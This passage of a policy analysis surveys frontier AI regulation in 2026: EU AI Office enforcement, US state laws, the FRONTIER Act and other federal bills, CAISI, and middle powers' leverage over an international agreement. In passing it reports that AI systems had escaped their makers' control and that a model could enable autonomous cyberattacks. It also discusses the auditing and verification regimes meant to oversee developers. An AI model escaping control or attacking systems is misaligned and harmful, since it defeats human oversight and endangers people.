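Verification may be the most serious gap. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

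Verification matters because it can make cheating more expensive than complying. Suppose the company with $60 billion of revenue would have to spend $90 million to meet a duty properly, and would face the maximum fine of $1.8 billion if the Office caught it cheating. Considering only these sums, cheating has the lower expected cost if the chance of that fine is below 5%. A few officials who can recognise a bad evaluation might raise the chance from 2% to 10%, which would make complying cheaper. The risks to its reputation and market access give the company further reasons to comply, but those also depend on somebody noticing the cheating.

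This makes a skilled technical recruit unusually valuable, provided managers are willing to act on what that person finds. Political pressure from Washington could make them less willing. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month, the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law.

The Commission has reasons to avoid a similar fight over AI. It calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", with formal powers to be used when those discussions are not enough. The discussions can work well because a company may admit a weakness more readily in private, but they can also become a way to avoid confrontation. Christoph suggests judging them by whether they produce meaningful commitments or only vague assurances.

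Pressure has not led the EU to drop its rules for frontier models. It relaxed the timetable for high-risk systems, partly because European companies and governments also complained, but kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the frontier model rules. This is modest evidence that the EU will hold firm. A first expensive decision against an American AI company would be much stronger evidence.

Mok doubts that the Brussels effect will be as strong for AI as it was for privacy. He argues that the effect is passive, because it relies on companies accepting Europe's rules to reach its market. The United States and China now use subsidies and export controls to compete over AI, while other countries want their own models, data and rules. Even France and Germany have complained that the AI Act burdens small companies.

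These are better reasons to doubt that governments will copy the Act than to doubt that companies will obey it. A country that wants its own language model may reject European rules, but OpenAI still wants customers in Germany. Mok himself thinks the European market is still attractive. He also wrote in 2025, before anyone could see how the AI Office would use its powers.

In her 2025 paper *The EU's AI Power Play*, Raluca Csernatoni, a researcher at Carnegie Europe, warns that the EU's shift from regulation towards deregulation, made in the hope of catching up in the AI race, could undermine its credibility as a leader in AI governance. The delay to the high-risk rules fits her warning, but the August requests fit it less well, since the Commission began enforcing the model rules as soon as it could. Her argument would be much stronger if the EU postponed or weakened the model rules too.

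### Did American states copy the Code?

State laws are the most direct way EU rules could become law for American companies at home. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are both fairly similar to the Code's safety chapter. They require large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

The dates are only weak evidence that the states copied the EU. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the final Code appeared, but drafts had been public since November 2024, so legislators could have borrowed from them. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, added its main transparency duties the same week the final Code came out, but he attributed them to recommendations from an expert group convened by California's governor.

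The technical details also seem to come from American sources. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and ten times the EU's. California also requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, while the Code mainly requires them to send theirs to the AI Office. New York later amended its law to follow California's more closely, so any European influence there may have come through California.

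California legislators and EU drafters could both have started from promises that AI companies had already made, which would explain much of the resemblance between their rules. Leading companies had started to publish safety frameworks in 2023, and 16 of them promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

There is better evidence of a company using the Code to lobby a state government. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Bradford describes this as one way EU rules spread. A company that already follows them has a reason to ask its own government for similar rules. However, OpenAI was partly trying to avoid additional duties, and SB 53 does not exempt companies that signed the Code.

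The Code may have made SB 53 easier to pass, because companies that had just accepted similar duties in Europe would have struggled to argue that they were impossible in California. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the Code changed a vote. Someone who joins the AI Office mainly to influence American law would be relying on a connection that is still largely speculative.

California also went further than the EU on one point that matters for frontier safety. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Unless Congress overrides the law, California officials have a clear right to this information, while lawyers in Brussels still disagree about whether EU law covers internal use.

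## How much can the US federal government get done?

Congress has more than once considered overriding state AI laws such as California's, but so far it has declined. It has also passed no frontier AI safety law of its own. The main reason for ranking federal work first is the federal government's power over AI companies, but that power makes a post valuable only if officials use it, or if the person in the post can affect whether and how they use it.

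### Attempts to block state laws

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package. The House passed the bill with the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. 80,000 Hours credits the defeat to a coalition of child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups. The breadth of that coalition helps explain the margin, but it also makes the vote poor evidence of how many senators want rules for frontier AI, since a senator could oppose the ban purely to protect children or musicians.

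Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and the White House wanted the ban in a defence bill. When that failed too, the White House ordered the Justice Department to take action against states that had passed AI protections, according to Lori Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). Trahan is not a neutral source, since she is a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts and a sponsor of one of the main federal bills. The executive order can't repeal a state law, however. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, and California's law has been in force since January 2026.

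The most important thing Congress did for AI safety in 2025 was to remove a clause that would have blocked every state law on frontier AI for a decade. Congressional staff who helped remove it may have done a great deal of good.

### How California and New York passed their laws

US government work includes state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which bind the same companies that a federal law would. Both laws require these companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

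SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for certain harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it seven months later. Newsom then set up an expert panel, whose recommendations gave Wiener a template for SB 53. Wiener's office and the advocacy groups behind the bill had a placeholder ready by January 2025. To keep the bill advancing through the legislature, they limited it to the largest companies and dropped mandatory third-party audits. The governor's office was mostly uninvolved until August, then brokered the final terms. Newsom signed the bill in September.

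The law took 19 months from the first bill, SB 1047, but only about eight from the placeholder. 80,000 Hours argues that the coalition and policy work from the failed bill allowed the second to pass quickly. People who worked on SB 1047 would have seemed to have had no impact in late 2024, but a lot a year later.

The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored California's SB 53, played a leading role in passing New York's RAISE Act. New York's governor now wants to build on the law, according to Trahan. Illinois has since become the first state to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers, a requirement California had traded away. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law. The Illinois law suggests that more demanding bills can pass.

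State officials have therefore made binding rules for frontier AI, while Congress has made none. But Congress could override the state rules, and most of the federal plans of 2026 would have partly done so.

### The two House bills

In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, with two more members of each party in support. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. Breaking the safety rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

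The draft also provided for audits. CAISI, the federal testing body, would have been the lead administrator, and state attorneys general would have shared enforcement, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reports that CAISI would have received $300 million. Spread over three years, that would be ten times its present budget.

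In return, states could not have regulated the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated their use. This part drew most of the criticism. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also lists industry and labour groups among the opponents. LawAI, which does legal research on AI, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

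Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks on changes and introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its duties grow with the company. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on a new model's capabilities and risks when it deploys the model, and reports critical safety incidents.
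- Developers with over $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years also publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an annual independent audit.
- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending also hire a federally licensed verification organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time.

Under the bill, a verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding that the danger remained. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the bill would give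 officials clear authority over internal use.

Much of the bill's effect would depend on officials. Verifiers would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to do that. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers, so a handful of people in that office could decide whether audits are serious investigations or checklists.

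The preemption clause is narrower than in June. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as its targets. The clause doesn't cover whistleblower protections, so that part of SB 53 might survive. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the federal rules.

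Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill after the changes, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

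### The Senate talks

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators had several competing plans, including one from Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Under another measure, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would have enforced disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

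The plan with the best prospects came from bipartisan Senate talks. The draft bill would override state AI laws, legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care"), and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the talks the likeliest route to action that year, but the senators disagreed about how far to go.

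Advocates wanted to go further. In a letter of 16 September published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for, at a minimum, binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to add their own rules. The negotiators' draft conflicted with the last of these. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether there would be a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

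### What agencies did without a new law

CAISI's testing depends on voluntary agreements. Under President Biden, leading companies promised to share details of their models with the new body and to follow federal guidelines on tests and transparency. CAISI kept testing under President Trump, when it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order included no funding, which only Congress can provide. That September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply, according to ABC News.

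CAISI has had a bad year. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since. CAISI was still publishing assessments in July, but in August members of Congress asked why it had stopped releasing its safety reports. Reuters relayed that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials around April to help run CAISI, months before the plan to move three of its senior staff.

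Some critics told ABC News that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen. Either way, the lack of published findings is worrying for a prospective employee, because an unpublished finding can help only the company that receives it and the officials who see it, and outsiders can't use it to press for a law.

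Although Congress was largely gridlocked in this period, the chip rule and the interruption of British testing show that executive branch officials can act forcefully when they want to. The difficulty for someone worried about AI safety is that the president's advisers set the direction of AI policy, and most of what they have done for frontier safety has depended on companies' consent.

### The midterms and the plans for 2027

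Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. From January they can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block its nominees (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They will also control the committees and their subpoena power (Bracy 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). None of this requires a new law. A committee could, for example, demand the reports that CAISI has stopped publishing.

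Passing a law is harder. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Trump can also veto whatever passes (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which on Hashim's numbers would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Trump's opposition would therefore make a difficult task nearly hopeless.

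Hashim predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in early 2027 and require testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could make him distrust the advisers who opposed regulation, and because AI companies are softening their opposition.

Members of Congress are already working on proposals for such a bill. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act so that independent evaluators would work inside the largest companies. Developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and the government could order specific fixes or pause a model. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would leave states free to adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety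 Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

| Plan | Main duties and powers | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House, June) | Safety frameworks, audits, $300 million for CAISI | Overrides laws on model development for three years | The FRONTIER Act has replaced its frontier safety provisions |
| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | Frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency suspensions | Bars new state duties in three areas | Never reached a floor vote; Trahan is revising it |
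| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled before the election |
| SAFE AI Act (House, November) | Frameworks, incident reports, fines, emergency power to stop a model | States may go further | Outline only |

The plans agree on much, including safety frameworks and some power to stop a dangerous model. They differ most over how to treat state laws, and the people on each side of that dispute now mostly want regulation. Their disagreement could block a bill as easily as industry lobbying could. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the midterms, though the elections could lead to a federal standard.

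The election was a weaker mandate for frontier safety than it may look. Trahan writes that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one. But people vote against data centres for many reasons, such as electricity prices, and Hashim himself doubts that AI decided many votes outside those local contests. In an argument summarized in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the columnist Casey Newton recalls that politicians were also determined to regulate social media after 2016. Congress never passed meaningful rules, and judges and juries did most of the regulating.

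### Does deadlock make a federal post worth less?

Two years of bills in Congress have produced no law. A pessimist would conclude that the federal government's great powers are mostly theoretical and that people should value a federal post less. An optimist would say the post is valuable because Congress has decided so little. Almost every important detail is still open, and a policy window seems to be opening.

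The disagreement becomes clearer if one separates influence over whether a bill passes from influence over what it says. Let *p* be the chance that it passes. Someone who improves the odds of passage by a tenth raises that chance by roughly:

*change in the chance of passage = 0.1 × p × (1 − p)*

This is less than one percentage point when *p* is 10% or 90%, and about two and a half when it is 50%. Someone who improves the bill's wording has an effect proportional to *p*, since better wording matters only if the bill passes. If they make the law 5% more valuable, their expected contribution is 0.5% of its value at *p* = 10% and 4.5% at *p* = 90%.

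Working on a closely contested bill is a good use of time, as the optimists say, even though the pessimists are right that working on a hopeless one is not. If the midterms raised the chance of a strong law from 10% to 50%, winning votes became nearly three times as valuable and drafting became five times as valuable. It also became more valuable to stop a bad clause, such as one that replaces strong state laws with weak federal rules.

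Some evidence suggests that drafts can still change. Criticism of the June draft led to a narrower preemption clause and stronger audits within seven weeks. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, one of the Democrats behind the draft, said he had supported it as a way to develop a better bill. But much of the criticism came from advocacy groups, so this is stronger evidence for working on federal policy than for working for the federal government.

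The same seven weeks show how hard it is to pick the right office to work in. The June draft put CAISI in charge, while the FRONTIER Act gave the rulemaking to an Under Secretary whose position doesn't exist yet. Someone who joined CAISI in June to help run the new system could have found by late July that the work was now planned for another part of the Commerce Department.

The first half of 2027 should help settle whether the optimistic or the pessimistic reading is right. The optimistic reading would become much more plausible if at least four Republican senators sponsored a strong bill, if Trump said he would sign one, or if Congress gave CAISI a larger budget and the administration gave it a permanent director. Hearings and subpoenas without a floor vote would support the pessimistic reading, as would a veto threat that few Republicans were willing to defy. Speeches and newly introduced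 bills are weak evidence either way, because 2026 had plenty of both.

### Someone who needs two years to become useful

A person who starts in Washington in January 2027 and needs two years to become useful will be ready in January 2029. By then, the Congress elected in November 2026 will have just ended, and Trump's term will have a few weeks left at most. If Hashim is right about a law in early 2027, the newcomer will miss the drafting. If that law follows a timetable like the FRONTIER Act's, they will also miss the first rules, which would be due about six months after it passes.

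They would still be in time for much else. By then, companies would have gone through their first audits, and officials would know which rules had failed. A new administration would be choosing its appointees and deciding how strictly to enforce the law. If Congress had adopted a three-year override of state laws, like the one in the June draft, it would have to decide in 2030 whether to renew the override.

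If Congress stays deadlocked, the newcomer arrives as a new president and Congress take up the question again. Trahan similarly writes that the next president will inherit whatever Congress builds, or fails to build, by then. There will be work to do in 2029 either way, so a newcomer's decision should depend less on the forecast for 2027 than an experienced person's should. Someone who negotiated SB 53 in Sacramento could be useful to a congressional committee within weeks, so the present opening gives them a strong reason to move now.

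Two years may also be too pessimistic for some posts. If Congress creates a new office to license verifiers, nobody there will have done the job before, and an auditor or a model evaluator might be as useful as a long-serving official. New members of Congress will also be hiring in January. Because a bill needs Republican votes, an aide to one of the few Republican senators who might support it could matter more than another aide to a Democrat who already does.

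The most serious objection to a two-year apprenticeship is the speed of AI progress. If METR's trend continues, the length of tasks that models can complete will grow about a hundredfold by January 2029. Someone who expects the decisive moments to come before then should look for a post that uses skills they already have, in whichever government will hire them. Someone who expects them later has time to learn, and could reduce the risk of choosing the wrong institution by learning a skill that several institutions need. CSIS found four measures that recur in American and foreign rules for frontier developers, including safety frameworks. A person who learns to judge whether a safety framework is sound could use that skill in Congress or the Commerce Department, or in Sacramento or Brussels if the federal government does nothing.

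## Can other countries shape an international agreement on AI?

Even a strong American law would not cover most Chinese developers, and a later Congress could repeal it. An international agreement could cover developers in several countries. Middle powers are countries with substantial economic or diplomatic influence that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Canada, the UK, France and Japan. If middle powers can help bring about an agreement, a Canadian or Dutch official could affect companies over which their own government has little authority.

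Most frontier developers are American, and the Trump administration has opposed new international bodies for AI. Other governments would have to persuade the administration to change its position, wait for a different administration, or reach an agreement without the United States. Their chances depend partly on how much bargaining power they have.

### What middle powers can offer or withhold

| Asset | How a government could use it | Main cost | Could the US block it? |
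|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-printing machines (Netherlands) | Put conditions on export licences or servicing | Lost sales and American retaliation | Partly, by withholding American parts |
| Chip materials and equipment (Japan) | Restrict exports | Customers look for other suppliers | Partly, through pressure on an ally |
| Chip fabrication (Taiwan) | Put conditions on chip sales | Weaker American military support | Very probably, through pressure |
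| Large markets (the EU, Japan and others) | Make safety measures a condition of sale | Late or missing products, and possible tariffs | It can retaliate but can't repeal foreign laws |
| Testing expertise (UK) | Test models and share the methods | Mostly money | Yes, for unreleased American models |
| Diplomatic convening (UK, Canada) | Host talks and draft the text | Officials' time and political goodwill | It can refuse to sign |

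The Netherlands has the most leverage through hardware, because its government licenses ASML's exports and Taiwan's TSMC needs more of ASML's chip-printing machines to expand. In theory, the Dutch government could refuse to license further deliveries unless the American companies that buy TSMC's chips accept outside safety tests.

The Dutch have already used their licences to support US policy. American officials pressed them to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and they have never let the company ship one there. Using the licences against American companies would be much riskier. ASML makes part of the machines' light source in San Diego, so the US government could stop production too. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence.

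The threat would also take a long time to work, because it would not affect existing chips and factories. If a new machine takes a year to start producing chips, and the chips take another six months to reach data centres, a halt in deliveries would have no effect on data centres for 18 months. If METR's trend continued, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 32-fold in that time. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster, but it would also disrupt the supply of chips for phones and laptops.

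Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that chipmakers use to print circuits. This gives Japan leverage, but a country that uses such leverage gives its customers a reason to stop depending on it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chip materials that South Korean factories needed. South Korean companies looked for other suppliers, and their government subsidised domestic production. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 as part of a wider reconciliation.

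Taiwan could do the most immediate damage to American AI companies, but it is the least likely to try because it depends on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. It also belongs to neither the United Nations nor the G20, the group of large economies, so it might be left out of the talks.

A rough model shows why such threats are hard to use. Let *B* be what a country would gain if Washington gave in, *C* the cost to the country of carrying out its threat, and *q* the probability that Washington gives in first:

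*expected value of the threat = qB − (1 − q)C*

If carrying out the threat would hurt the country three times as much as the concession would help it, the threat is worth making only if *q*, the chance that the United States gives in, is above 75%. American officials can work this out too, so they may assume that the country is bluffing. Several countries acting together would have a better chance, because they could share the harm and would be harder to punish.

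TSMC and ASML might be more useful after the United States had joined an agreement than before. If governments agreed to limit or inspect very large collections of chips, they would need to know where the chips were. TSMC knows how many it makes and for whom, and ASML knows where its chipmaking machines are. Dutch or Taiwanese export officials could help check compliance, which would be much less dangerous than trying to force Washington to sign.

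Countries can use their markets as leverage more easily than their factories, as the EU has shown with the AI Act, and they have more leverage when they combine their markets. Take again a frontier company that earns $60 billion a year, $12 billion of it in the EU, and suppose that Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together bring in another $9 billion. If a safety rule cost the company $15 billion a year, it might leave the EU to avoid the rule, but it would be less likely to leave all these markets, where it earns $21 billion. Few useful rules, however, cost anything close to $15 billion. For a cheap rule, such as one requiring outside tests, the EU market is big enough by itself, and a coalition mainly adds protection against American retaliation.

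Britain can offer testing expertise, but the US government can take away much of its value. In June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two models, Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company had given 15 partner countries access to Mythos. The government later lifted the order, but in September the White House interfered with British testing. British testers can still examine Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, so they would keep some of their usefulness even if they lost all access to American models.

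Hosting summits takes few resources and has produced the clearest results so far. In 2023, Britain persuaded the United States, China and the EU to sign a non-binding joint declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Britain and South Korea then hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, which led AI companies to promise to publish safety frameworks. Some frameworks already existed, so the hosts deserve only part of the credit, but few other diplomatic efforts by middle powers have come as close to changing what frontier developers do.

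### Would they spend their leverage on safety?

A country with leverage has to decide what to ask for. Much of the 2026 debate about middle powers is about access to American AI, and a government that uses its leverage to get access may have little left to negotiate for safety.

Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argue for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that a country's best strategy depends on two things. One is how fast the best systems improve. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-source models. Together these produce four scenarios, each of which would also pose a different problem for an international agreement:

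| Carnegie's scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | The problem for a safety agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | It needs to bind only a few developers, but they are American and there is little time |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | It needs to bind the same few developers, with more time to negotiate |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Many developers have dangerous models, including some in China |
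| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | There are many developers, but time to build common standards |

Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. They think the best option for some countries in a Chokepoint World may be to make themselves indispensable enough that the United States keeps giving them access to its models. This is sound economic advice, but it is less encouraging for someone who wants a safety agreement. If the Dutch government had threatened to withhold chipmaking machines unless it got access to the next Mythos, it could hardly make the same threat to demand testing.

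One request can sometimes serve both aims. A government might ask that its testing institute receive each new model before release, which would give the government early access and a chance to find dangerous flaws. An adviser in The Hague or Tokyo could do a lot of good by getting that request onto the list, since the foreign and economic ministries will probably write the list with other priorities in mind.

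Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice about the technology they use. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are also stronger together on security. Canada's AI strategy, published in June, goes further and proposes that a coalition of democracies pool their research, talent, computing power and government purchasing to offer an alternative to the dominant companies, according to Newswav's *Canada PM issues warning over AI and lays out strategy*.

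Government purchasing is the part of that plan most relevant to safety. If ten governments refused to buy any model that an independent body had not tested, companies would have a reason to cooperate with the testers without any parliament having to pass a law. Pooling computing power to build a rival model could reduce safety by adding another competitor to the AI race.

Lindsay Newman, an associate fellow at Chatham House, argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) that middle powers base this whole project on the mistaken assumption that states are still the main actors. She says private companies already hold much of the power these countries want, and notes that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP and just above Japan's. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, since GDP measures a year's output and market value is the price of owning a company. The June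 order to Anthropic also weakens her argument, because one government cut off a leading company's foreign users with a single instruction, which shows that the company was not more powerful than that state. Her argument holds better for Canada or Japan, which could not have given such an order.

The columnist Gideon Rachman is also sceptical, but for a different reason. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), he warns that smaller nations already rely dangerously on the great powers, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Dependence makes confrontation riskier, so it is a strong objection to threats involving chips. It is a weaker one to sharing test results or hosting talks, which don't require anyone to defy Washington.

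### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has made the most specific institutional proposal. In mid-September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with counterparts from the G20 and the G7. Solomon said the new body would evaluate AI models before release, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

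The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an odd model for that job because it cannot make binding law and does not inspect individual banks. The FSB (2026) describes its work as coordinating national financial authorities and international standard-setters, and promoting effective rules. It relies on its members to carry out its recommendations at home. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, so he knows these limits well.

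The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) handling of Anthropic's Mythos model shows what a similar board for AI could do. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in April the FSB was collecting information from members about the risk that Mythos would enable autonomous cyberattacks, so that it could share the findings with regulators and central banks. By August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, was urging governments to prioritize the safe release of models.

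A Technology Stability Board could collect incident reports and compare testing methods no matter which countries joined. If an AI model attacked a hospital in Toronto, British and Japanese officials could learn within days how it got in. Evaluating unreleased models would be much harder without the United States, because American companies would have to hand the models over and the White House would have to let them.

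The proposal also doesn't say what would happen after a bad test result. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes several possible bodies, including one that would establish a scientific consensus on risks and another that would set standards, help governments implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. One model for the standards body is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with more suspicion. This can put pressure even on governments that aren't members, but only because the biggest financial centres are. A board without the United States could publish a similar list of AI companies, but it would have less influence over them.

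Canada's enthusiasm is recent. Solomon took office in 2025 promising not to "over-index" on regulation, and said Canada would not act alone if the United States and China were uninterested, according to the Saskatchewan news site paNOW. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea but nothing binding came of it. By September, Canada was promoting a new institution of its own.

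It is still unclear how much Canada will invest in the idea. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). He sounded more urgent on 3 December, when he told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

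Other support has mostly been for the general aim. Australia's prime minister backed stronger safeguards and human oversight in September (Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026)). But The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have asked EU leaders to endorse the Canadian board by name, with support from two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. There is little sign so far that another government has promised the board money or staff. That makes the proposal fragile, but it also means a few Canadian officials could be deciding what the board would do.

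### How Washington has responded

The United States stated its objection before Carney made his proposal. On 1 September, at the start of a G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) points out that the United States opposed any body that could write rules, whatever the rules were. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety.

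The Americans got most of what they wanted. The next day, the ministers approved a statement warning against excessively strict rules for new technologies such as AI, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*, a Thai news report. The G20 can't force countries to comply, but national officials can cite its language to justify acting or not acting at home.

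G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. Andy Burnham, who hopes to broker a global AI deal that year, says that Britain's relationships with the EU, the United States and China, together with its AI Security Institute, make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Trump acknowledges some risks from AI but has called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX".

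The G20 presidency would let British officials control the agenda and write the first draft, which would give them real influence over the wording. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could still block a text it opposed. A British official could spend 2027 negotiating an ambitious text and end up with one with little substance.

According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU is renewing its push for a global pact on AI now that Trump's party has lost control of Congress. It hopes that Trump's weaker position and voters' hostility to technology companies will help. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. The Commission is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

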